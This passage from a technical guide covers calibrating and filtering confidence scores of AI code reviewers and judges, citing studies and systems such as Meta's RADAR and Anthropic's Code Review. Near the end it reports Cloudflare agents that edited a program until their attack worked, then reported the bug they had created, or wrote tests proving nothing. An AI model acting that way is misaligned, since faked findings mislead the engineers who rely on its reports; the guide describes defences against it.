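| Relative costs | Required probability | Best groups to act on | Total cost | Groups chosen from raw scores | Total cost |
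|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *L* | 0.5 | 95, 85 | 124 | 95, 85, 65 | 144 |
| *L* = 4*F* | 0.2 | 95, 85, 65 | 180 | All four | 220 |
| *F* = 9*L* | 0.9 | None | 180 | 95 | 420 |

The last row could describe a gate that blocks a merge, where a false alarm holds up sound work. No group reaches the required 90%, so the gate should block nothing. A team that trusted the raw scores would block merges over all 120 findings scored 95, and 36 of those findings would be false alarms.

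The rule can also be used to work out which teams an existing cutoff suits. If the scores were accurate, the Claude Code plugin's default cutoff of 80 would suit a team for which a false comment is four times as harmful as a missed problem. In the example, the same cutoff separates findings that are real 55% of the time from findings that are real 40% of the time, so it suits a team for which the two mistakes are about equally harmful.

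*L* usually varies between findings. If missing a data-loss bug does 20 times as much harm as posting a false comment, the reviewer should post a suspected one at any probability above about 5%. The cutoff for a misspelt word should be much higher. A system can apply different cutoffs only if it records severity separately from confidence. *L* should count only the harm caused by not posting the finding, so it is smaller if tests would catch the problem anyway. *F* may grow with the number of false comments, since developers who see many of them may start to ignore the real ones.

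### Fitting a correction

Recalibration turns raw scores into probabilities that the cost rule can use. The team collects findings with known outcomes, fits a correction to some of them and checks it on the rest. Checking the correction on the findings used to fit it would make it look better than it is.

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

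Here *s* is the raw score as a fraction. The software chooses *a* and *b* to make the known outcomes as probable as possible. The number *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and *b* moves them all up or down. Some versions use *s* itself instead of its logit.

Temperature scaling drops *b* and divides the logit by a single number *T*. Values of *T* above 1 pull every score towards 50%. The next table shows each method's best fit to the 400 findings, with *a* = 0.67 and *b* = −1.01 for Platt scaling and *T* = 3 for temperature scaling.

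| Raw score | Share real | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| 85 | 55% | 54% | 64% |
| 65 | 40% | 36% | 55% |
| 25 | 12% | 15% | 41% |

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other, so the findings scored 65 stay above 50% even though most of them are false. It also raises the score of 25, which was already too high. This reviewer's scores are too high at every level, so the correction has to be able to lower all of them.

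Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of real findings in its group. It would reproduce the "share real" column exactly, but it is unreliable when groups are small. In a group of 20 findings, one changed label moves the corrected score by five points.

Isotonic regression sets the groups from the data and never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected score. Suppose 40 findings have scores in the 90s and 55% of them are real, while 20 have scores in the 80s and 60% of them are real. The method merges the two groups and gives all 60 findings a corrected score of 57%.

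According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tested corrections on models that classify code, Platt scaling can fail if the share of correct answers doesn't rise steadily with the score. Isotonic regression handles uneven rises, but it also assumes that the share never falls as the score rises.

Platt and temperature scaling preserve the order of the findings as long as *a* and *T* are positive, so they leave AUROC unchanged. If the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed defect are the same for every finding, a team could get the same decisions by choosing the raw cutoff directly from labelled findings. A correction is more useful if developers see the score or if either harm varies between findings.

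Correcting a badly calibrated score can also make it worth keeping. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks and one kind of decision-tree model were well calibrated without correction, but three other types of model gave the best probabilities once corrected.

### One correction or several

In their study of code revision, Lin and colleagues tested these methods on 14 open models. The models did three tasks: fixing bugs, repairing vulnerabilities, and code refinement, which means revising code in response to reviewers' comments. For each task, the researchers fitted corrections on 1,615 to 1,917 examples and tested them on 777 to 1,041 others. The scores describe the chance that a proposed code change is correct, rather than the chance that a review finding is correct, so the results apply to findings only by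 analogy.

A single Platt correction often failed when the raw score averaged all the token probabilities. For most models on bug fixing, these averages differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between correct and incorrect revisions. Because the difference was so small, the fitted curve often gave every revision nearly the same score, close to the model's overall accuracy. As with the constant score of 45 in the earlier example, a cutoff on such scores can't separate correct revisions from incorrect ones.

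The probability of the least certain token separated correct from incorrect revisions much better. On bug fixing, the gap was 0.13 to 0.26 when only an exact match with the developers' fix counted as correct. A single Platt correction then worked well for bug fixing and vulnerability repair, but not for code refinement. Reviewers' comments range from crashes to design preferences, and the same raw score can mean different things for different requests. The test examples also differed from those used to fit the correction.

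Lin and colleagues therefore grouped revisions by their raw score and the content of the code and the request, and fitted a separate Platt correction to each group. Revisions that fit no group either got the overall correction or kept their raw score. The table gives averages over the 14 models. A revision counts as correct if it brought the code closer to the developers' version.

| Task | Models with a near-constant score from average token probability | ECE, least certain token, one correction | ECE, least certain token, one correction per group |
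|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 5 of 14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Vulnerability repair | 8 of 14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Code refinement | 3 of 14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The separate corrections nearly halved the error on code refinement but made little difference elsewhere. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the grouping settings that gave the best calibration results. In a follow-up with two models, finding good settings required labels for 20% to 40% of the new test examples, or 180 to 360 revisions.

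The choice of raw score also limited which cutoffs were usable. When CodeLlama-70B fixed bugs and only exact matches counted as correct, no corrected score based on all the tokens exceeded 0.44, so a cutoff of 0.80 would have hidden every revision. Scores based on the least certain token, with separate corrections, allowed cutoffs up to 0.73.

A reviewer's findings may need separate corrections too, such as one for security bugs and another for style problems. The models' tendency to be more overconfident on hard questions also supports this. However, each group needs its own labelled findings, and Lin and colleagues never set the minimum group size below 50.

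The study also compared the correction methods, using the two best models for each task. Histogram binning and isotonic regression had ECEs within about 0.03 of Platt scaling's. Temperature scaling's ECE was up to 0.19 higher than Platt scaling's on some bug-fixing and vulnerability tests. It was sometimes the lowest on code refinement, but usually because the method squeezed the scores into a narrower range.

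With very few labels, temperature scaling has an advantage because it fits only one number. Afrin and Shihab (2026) used 16 labels from the task at hand to correct the stated confidence of AI judges in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Temperature scaling made the Brier score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 12% for Platt scaling. Together, the two studies suggest using temperature scaling with a few dozen labels at most, Platt scaling with a few hundred, and isotonic regression only with a thousand or more.

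### Why a correction expires

A correction fitted to one set of findings can become wrong for later ones, even if the reviewer stays the same. In the example, 45% of the candidate findings are real. If the team's code improved and only 20% of new candidates were real, the correction would be wrong even if the scores for real and false findings were distributed as before.

In the example, 84 of the 180 real findings (47%) and 36 of the 220 false ones (16%) scored 95, so 70% of the findings with that score were real. If 400 new candidates include 80 real findings and 320 false ones, about 37 real and 52 false findings will score 95 at the same rates, and only 42% of the findings with that score will be real.

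The general calculation multiplies the odds that a finding is real by the change in the overall odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.45/0.55}$$

The last factor is about 0.31. The other three groups fall from 55%, 40% and 12% to 27%, 17% and 4%. If both mistakes are equally bad, no group is now worth posting. If a team kept its cutoff of 80, its precision would fall from 64% to 35%. Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC would stay the same, so a team that tracked only those would miss the problem.

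This calculation requires the score to depend only on whether the finding is real. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same assumption about AI judges because the judge and its prompt stay the same. But the material being judged can change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model may answer the same prompts in a different style or at greater length, and the judge may be biased for or against those differences. A team whose developers switch coding assistants could therefore need a new correction even if it doesn't change the reviewer.

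Afrin and Shihab measured how well corrections fitted in one task area work in another. Their judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summarisation and code generation. The table covers 448 transfers from one area to another with eight small judges, whose raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
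|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, adjusted for an estimated new base rate | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 local labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 local labels | −0.171 | 9% |

The base-rate adjustment estimated the new share of correct answers from unlabelled scores. It helped in simulations where only that share had changed, but it did harm when the judges moved to a different kind of task. A team can use the odds calculation to see how much a change in the base rate might matter, but the result is no substitute for new labels.

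Local labels gave the best results, but the improvement was smaller than it looks. Even the best method left an average Brier score of about 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a 50% chance. Much of the benefit may simply have come from making very overconfident judges less extreme. Each correction borrowed from a single area was also based on only 24 labels, so unreliable fits probably caused some of the harm those corrections did.

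Corrections from another area were riskier for judges with better raw scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted in another area worsened it by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 local labels improved it by the same amount and made no transfer worse. The result covers only one judge in 56 transfers, but it is a reason not to apply an old correction to a newer model by default.

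A poor correction can also harm decisions more than it harms the Brier score. In another test, the judges accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other areas lowered many scores below that threshold, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728.

Changing the model behind the reviewer or the scorer is a reason to fit a new correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one set of labels across the models being judged can distort estimates of their accuracy, and can distort comparisons between them even more. A new scoring prompt can also change the scores for identical findings, as earlier experiments showed. A new programming language or repository changes the share of findings that are real problems and the difficulty of those problems.

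Smaller changes may not matter much. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) chose cutoffs for text classifiers that would accept 80% of cases, then changed how common each category was. After a moderate change, the cutoffs still accepted close to 80%. However, the error rate among accepted cases can change even if the number accepted doesn't.

A team can test a correction by comparing the corrected scores with new outcomes. If 50 recent findings have an average corrected score of 60%, about 30 of them should be real, and a count of 18 would be a clear warning. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses this kind of test to check whether a correction still applies.

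Comparing only the average score with overall accuracy can miss serious errors. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, half of the answers score 25% and half score 75%, and at first these scores are accurate. Then the relationship reverses, so that 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are. Overall accuracy stays at 50%, which still matches the average score, so the team should check high and low scores separately. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data without either labels for it or an assumption about how it differs from the old data.

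### Cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate

Even without any change, a cutoff can look better on the labelled findings than it is. If 9% of the posted findings in a small sample are false, the long-run rate could easily be 15%. Conformal risk control and related methods account for this by choosing a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a target with a stated level of certainty, even if the raw scores aren't calibrated.

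A simple version starts with a target error rate and a random sample of labelled findings. For each possible cutoff, the team counts the findings that pass and how many of them are false. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, taking the sample size into account. The team starts with the strictest cutoff and lowers it step by step, stopping the first time the upper limit exceeds the target. Without a fixed order like this, trying many cutoffs would increase the chance that one passes by luck.

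Suppose the team in the example wants to be 95% sure that no more than 40% of its posted comments are false. In the top group, 36 of the 120 findings (30%) are false, and the upper limit is about 38%, so the group passes. In the top two groups together, 72 of 200 (36%) are false. That rate is within the target, but the upper limit is about 42%, which exceeds it. The team can therefore post only the findings scored 95, unless it labels more findings and the limit comes down.

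*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this approach to AI judges that decide whether answers to factual questions are correct. If a judge is too uncertain about an answer, it searches the web and judges again with a second cutoff. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers set the cutoffs on about 1,000 labelled answers and tested them on another 1,000.

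The experiments covered 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. In every combination, the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over repeated random splits of the data, was at or below the target. But with a target of 5%, the judges gave verdicts on at most 21% of the answers, and in many combinations on almost none. With a target of 20%, they gave verdicts on between 14% and 100% of the answers, depending on the combination.

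With the 20% target, web search raised the share of verdicts from one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, more than half of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed within the targets.

Badshah and colleagues prove this guarantee for a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but their main procedure searches many pairs for the best one. They also report a more conservative version that accounts for the search. The labels in the main results came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

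Researchers have adapted related methods to other kinds of judgement. *SCOPE* (2026) controls errors when a judge chooses the better of two responses, and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) produces a range instead of a single rating. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several responses to a shortlist, then either picks one or escalates the decision. These tasks differ from judging a review finding, where the simple version described above fits if the finding is either real or false.

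Some targets are out of reach whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of outputs that a system must withhold if its overall error rate *μ* is above the target *α*:

$$\text{share withheld} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, 55% of the candidates are false. To reduce the false share of reported findings to 10%, the reviewer must withhold at least (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or half, of all candidates, even if it ranks them perfectly. With the actual scores, 30% of the findings in the top group are false, so no cutoff between the groups can meet the target.

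Kotte tested the approach on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. With targets of up to 20%, the best method found a cutoff it could guarantee in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data.

The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the cutoff during use failed just as often. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) lists methods for particular kinds of change, such as a new base rate, but a team would need to know which kind it faces.

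In the same 16 transfers, a monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those it withheld, never exceeded the target. Kotte proves that no method can give this kind of guarantee under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the cases it lets through. A review tool that relies on developers' reactions to posted comments has this limitation. To keep a guarantee as the code and the models change, the team also has to find out whether the withheld findings were real.

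## Checks that should stand beside the score

A cutoff can't separate real findings from false ones that have the same score. Telling them apart takes information the score doesn't contain, so companies that act on model reviews usually add other checks.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which decides whether a code change can take effect without a human reviewer. Meta built it because people could no longer keep up with the number of changes, which rose by 51% per developer in a year. The company attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents.

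Unlike the scores described so far, RADAR's score is a model's confidence that a change is safe, so the harmful mistake is a high score for a change that contains a bug.

### The layers of RADAR

RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and changes that need additional reviews. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible if the software fails.

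An automated change's eligibility depends on its source. Some changes come from programs that apply a fixed transformation throughout the codebase. Engineers can approve such a transformation once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the model reviewer. Others come from RACER, a Meta tool in which an AI agent follows prewritten instructions called runbooks. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few changes rejected by people or reverted, and enough completed changes to judge. Two runbooks that make identical changes can therefore be treated differently.

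Next, a separate machine-learning model assigns a Diff Risk Score by predicting whether a change will cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI-generated changes and the safest 50% for runbooks with strong records.

The model reviewer then reads the code for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding log messages, and for risks, such as logic errors and security holes. It accepts a change only if every part is of a safe kind, it finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

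RADAR also uses deterministic validation, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, the automated builds and tests for a human-written change must have an acceptable status. A change that fails any required layer goes to a human reviewer.

Approved automated changes still wait for a set period, during which a person can reject them. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. The delay and the cap limit the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices, but they don't make the review more accurate.

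### The contribution of the confidence rule

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and added about 331,000 of them to the codebase. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. These are good results for the system as a whole, but they don't show what the requirement of 8 out of 10 contributed.

The main reason is that RADAR selects low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have six times the average incident rate. The other 90% of changes account for the remaining 40% of incidents, so their rate is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44 times the average. In this example, sorting changes by risk score alone gives two groups whose incident rates differ more than thirteenfold, before a language model reads any code.

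The confidence rule did not apply to some changes, because approved fixed transformations skip the model reviewer. One part of Meta effectively turned off the risk score for automated changes and relied on the model reviewer instead. Separate results for that group would be informative, but the published rates pool all the changes. The rates also include about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not land. Any abandoned changes among these could not have caused an incident.

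Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. This comparison is observational too, and they acknowledge that other rules may have changed at the same time.

Engineers could test the confidence rule separately by taking changes that pass every other layer and reviewing a random sample from each side of the cutoff without seeing the scores. If changes scored 7 contained no more bugs than changes scored 8, the rule would only be adding work for human reviewers.

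### Findings that don't block a merge

Anthropic's hosted Code Review gives the model less authority. Several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks their findings against the code's behavior. The service then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25.

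Developers see a severity label instead of a confidence score. "Important" means a bug they should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that predates the pull request. The separate label distinguishes old bugs from nonexistent ones, whereas the plugin's rubric scores both 0. Each comment also has an expandable explanation of how the model verified the problem, so developers can inspect the evidence.

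Code Review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so by default it doesn't block a merge. Anthropic recommends having a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the code, approve each change. That person can still catch a bug that Code Review misses, whereas a bug that RADAR misses can go straight into the codebase, so RADAR needs stricter limits on what it accepts.

A team can build its own gate by having its software count the Important findings and block the merge if there are any. But the label describes how serious a bug would be, not how likely it is to exist, so the team would first have to measure how often Important findings are real. The gate must also recognise failed reviews, because a review that crashes or times out posts no findings and ends with the same neutral result as a completed one.

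A team can also raise the standard of evidence in its review instructions. Anthropic suggests requiring a file and line number for every claim about behaviour, so that the reviewer can't infer what a function does from its name.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The actual error rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore a false finding without marking it.

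### Agreement and rescoring

Some systems filter findings by having more models judge them. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, built one for C++ code at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It works in four steps:

1. Three reviewers examine the code and rate each of their comments from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how serious it is.
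2. The system drops comments rated 4 or lower on either of the first two questions and keeps each reviewer's five most serious comments.
3. Another model merges the comments and removes any that only one reviewer made.
4. Validators look at the code again, rescore the comments and drop the weak ones.

The researchers tested the system on past changes that had caused losses for the company. The table compares results before and after the validators, with the same model in every role.

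| Model | Key bugs found | Comments that were irrelevant or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.1% → 20.0% | 87.8% → 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% → 2.2% | 84.4% → 37.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.0% → 26.7% | 91.2% → 90.6% |
| Command R+ | 20.0% → 4.4% | 93.0% → 85.0% |
| Mistral Large | 26.7% → 26.7% | 91.1% → 87.1% |

Rescoring with Qwen2 lost a third of the key bugs and barely reduced the share of bad comments. Mistral's validators kept every key bug but removed few bad comments. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 45 changes, so Llama 405B's drop from 31.1% to 20.0% would mean going from 14 bugs to nine. These models are also old, so the exact figures matter less than the risk that a second opinion discards real bugs along with false findings.

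Requiring reviewers to agree didn't reduce the share of bad comments either. With Llama 405B and no validators, going from one reviewer to three raised that share from 83.3% to 87.8%, though it also raised the share of key bugs found from 26.7% to 31.1%. The reviewers apparently made many of the same bad comments, which then passed the agreement filter.

### The arithmetic of a second check

At a cutoff of 80, the example reviewer posts 200 findings, of which 128 are real and 72 are false. If a second check keeps 90% of the real findings, or about 115, the result depends on how many of the false ones it removes.

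| Filter | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 80 alone | 128 | 72 | 64% | 71% |
| Second check removes 75% of false findings | 115 | 18 | 86% | 64% |
| Second check removes 25% of false findings | 115 | 54 | 68% | 64% |

Both versions of the second check lose the same 13 or so real bugs, but one raises precision by 22 points and the other by only four.

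The general calculation uses the odds that a posted finding is real:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of real findings kept}}{\text{share of false findings kept}}$$

The odds that a finding is real start at 128 to 72, or 1.78. The better check keeps 90% of real findings and 25% of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. The weaker one keeps 90% and 75%, so it multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. A check that keeps 90% of both real and false findings multiplies the odds by 1, so it shortens the list without making it more reliable.

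A team should test a second check on findings that have already passed the first, because two validators can perform equally well on all the candidates but differ in how many false findings they remove after the cutoff. In the example, the cutoff hides 148 of the 220 false candidates and lets 72 through. Suppose a validator rejects 165 of the 220, or 75%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's, it should reject about 54 of the 72. But if it mostly accepts the same false findings as the scorer, it could reject 147 of the 148 that were already hidden and only 18 of the 72.

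The better version of the check removes 54 false comments but loses about 13 real bugs, so it helps only if a missed bug is less than about four times as harmful as a false comment. For the weaker version, the limit is about 1.4 times. A team that cares mostly about missed bugs may do better without either.

If a third check had the same 3.6 multiplier and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise to about 96% and recall would fall to 58%. But multiplying in this way is often too optimistic for AI judges.

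### How many opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

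The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Judges might also share more or fewer errors when reviewing code.

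Checking a finding with a different type of model doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with TypeSafe's probability model, Jev, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Looking for contradictions between models can also miss errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error produces no contradictions if it is internally consistent.

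In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested how much repetition helps in bug finding. Their benchmark contains 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. In an average run of GPT-5.6 Luna, about 7% of the findings matched one of these bugs, compared with 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten runs.

Most of the findings that didn't match were probably real bugs that nobody had fixed yet, so these figures don't measure how repetition affects the chance that a bug exists. Repetition was a weak guide to what maintainers would fix, but a much better guide to what other models would find. Other models found 87% of the benchmark bugs that Luna reported in all nine runs, but only 5% of those Luna never reported. A finding that several models report may just be one that models notice easily.

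### Evidence from running the code

Paina and colleagues checked whether the findings were real by giving each one to AI judges with access to the code and telling them to demonstrate the bug on realistic input. The judges confirmed about 85% of the findings. A person then graded 180 of the findings without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 93% of the 131 where both reached a conclusive verdict. The judges were still language models, but to demonstrate a bug they had to show the program misbehaving, so a convincing description was not enough.

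Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the choice of what to run makes a large difference. Six recent models reviewed short programs and proposed a fix for each one they rejected. Showing the models how each program handled the examples in its written requirement lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by only 1.5 percentage points. Those examples are usually simple, so a program with a rare fault can pass them all, and passing them is weak evidence about the fault a reviewer suspects.

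Running a reviewer's proposed fix helps test whether the reported bug is real. The software runs the original program and the fixed version on the same tests and on newly generated inputs. If both always give the same output, the supposed bug made no difference. If the fix fails where the original works, the reviewer probably misunderstood the program. These comparisons reversed 62 of 195 wrongful rejections, but they also cleared 11 buggy programs that the reviewers had correctly rejected.

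In 82 of the other wrongful rejections, the original program and the reviewer's fix gave different outputs. Farrag compared these outputs with the written requirement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the supposedly correct program in only two. Running the code therefore exposed bugs that the benchmark's labels missed.

A failing test isn't proof of a bug. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. Such a failure proves that the behaviour changed, but the developer may have intended the change. After filtering the failing tests, the researchers asked engineers about 41 of them. Eight had caught real bugs, including four that would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within minutes, because they were shown a description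 of the change in behaviour and asked whether they expected it.

Becker and colleagues combined AI judges with fixed rules to filter the failures. The rules look for signs such as a crashed test runner or a badly built stand-in for another part of the program. The two methods agreed only modestly, which the researchers take as a sign that they complement each other. Modest agreement could also mean that one method is unreliable, so interpreting it requires checking both against known outcomes.

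An agent that writes its own test can produce misleading evidence. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents that edited a program until their attack worked and then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that proved only that a function does what it is supposed to do. Cloudflare now requires every security finding to come with a test that runs on the unmodified code. A separate validator tries to disprove the finding and can't report findings of its own. For a proposed fix, the test should fail before the fix and pass after it.

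Teams also have to make sure that a test runs its checks. Farrag found that one benchmark's released tests defined their checks but never called them, so 252 buggy programs passed. When he called the checks, all 252 failed. Cloudflare had a similar problem when errors from a model provider arrived as ordinary text, which made failed tasks look like completed ones.

Applied to the memory leak in the login code, the possible checks differ in how much they depend on a model's reading of the code:

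| Check | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same scorer again | Whether the score is repeatable | The scorer may repeat its mistake |
| Ask a different model | A second reading of the same code | The models may share a misunderstanding |
| Trace the code path and quote every line that deletes the stored data | Lines that software or a person can check | The search may miss a deletion in another file |
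| Log in 1,000 times and count the stored entries | The program's actual behaviour | A timer may delete the entries an hour later |
| Apply the fix and repeat the test | Whether the suspected code causes the growth | The fix may break something else |

The first two checks mostly repeat a model's opinion. Running a test or reproducing the bug adds independent evidence, as long as the test measures the right thing. Amazon's RuleForge likewise runs rules on real traffic after a judge has scored them.

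Software can do only part of the work of tracing a finding to its evidence. It can confirm that the quoted lines exist, but someone still has to interpret them correctly. In Cisco's network-diagnosis system, a score that included whether the cited packets existed still predicted errors little better than chance. In the experiments on misleading tool notes, having a separate call check each claim against the code helped one model, but that check also depends on a model's interpretation of the code.

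Cursor's Bugbot began with repeated passes and a vote. In January 2026, Kaplan said one of its next major features would be running code to verify its own reports.

The main drawback of requiring a reproduction is that some real bugs are hard to reproduce. Cloudflare treats a finding as false if it has no working demonstration, but its agents have filed more than 25,000 requests for missing tools and environments, including one for a machine running a particular operating system. In the benchmark by Paina and colleagues, 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed needed a specific environment to appear, compared with 4.7% of those that agents reported. If a test could not run, or ran in the wrong environment, the team has learned little about the bug, so it should record the finding as unverified rather than false and have a person look at it if the possible harm is serious.

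## Tracking what became of each finding

The calculations for the 400 example findings were possible only because experienced developers had judged every one. A working team has to collect that information as it goes, by recording each finding when the reviewer produces it and adding later what became of it. For the memory leak in the login code, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
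|---|---|---|
| Finding | Pull request, commit, line and full text | Matching the finding to later fixes and bug reports |
| Score | 85, before any correction | Checking calibration |
| Versions | Models and prompts of the reviewer and the scorer | Separating results from before and after an update |
| Context | Code, description and tool results that the scorer received | Checking whether surrounding text moved the score |
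| Decision | Posted, with a cutoff of 80 | Knowing which findings developers could respond to |
| Outcome | Real: a test reproduced the leak | Comparing scores with results |

Each outcome needs a date and a note of how the team determined it, since a closed thread is much weaker evidence than a reproduced bug. The record should also include findings that the confidence cutoff hides.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when some of these fields are missing. The team runs Kleene, a review system at the Japanese company GA technologies that partly relies on rules drawn from past review comments. In 65 days, Kleene produced 13,287 candidate findings and withheld 5,590 of them, but kept the withheld findings in its log.

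Of the 464 rules that had a chance to be useful, 205 were never the basis for a finding. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relevant kind of code never came up or the agent never opened the rule, because Kleene didn't log which rules the agent read. They also couldn't compare models, because they hadn't fixed which model version Kleene used.

### A reliability diagram from the record

To draw a reliability diagram from these records, a team needs findings that scored above and below the cutoff, all from the same version of the reviewer, scorer and prompts. The team labels each finding as real, false or unverified, groups the findings by score as in the example of 400 findings, and plots each group with a margin of error.

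The margin matters because groups are often small. If 70% of a group's findings are real, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way for 120 findings and about 20 for 20 findings. Unverified findings add to the uncertainty. If 70 of the 120 findings in the top group are confirmed real, 30 are confirmed false and 20 are unverified, the true share of real findings could be anywhere from 58% to 75%.

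Using developers' reactions in place of labels can distort the diagram. Suppose developers fix 60% of the real problems and, for unrelated reasons, also edit the flagged lines of 10% of the false ones. In the running example, 70% of the findings scored 95 and 12% of those scored 25 are real, but the flagged lines would change for 45% and 16% of them. The diagram would therefore understate how often high-scored findings are real and slightly overstate it for low-scored ones.

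### What each outcome proves

| Outcome | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer accepts the comment | Someone agreed with it | Whether they checked it |
| Someone closes the thread | The discussion ended | Whether any code changed |
| The flagged line changes | Someone edited the line | Why they did, and whether the edit worked |
| A developer votes thumbs up or down | One reader's opinion | What everyone else thought |
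| The team reverts the change | The change was unwanted | Whether the finding described the reason |
| An incident occurs | The software failed in use | Whether the flagged problem caused it |
| Someone finds the same bug later | The finding was real | How many other bugs remain |

Reverts and incidents apply to a whole change, which may have had ten findings or none. They are also rare, and their rates depend on which changes a team lets through. The low rates for changes that Meta's RADAR reviewed are an example.

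Closed threads are much more common. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if its GitHub thread was marked resolved. The share resolved was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. AI agents had closed 1,627 of the threads.

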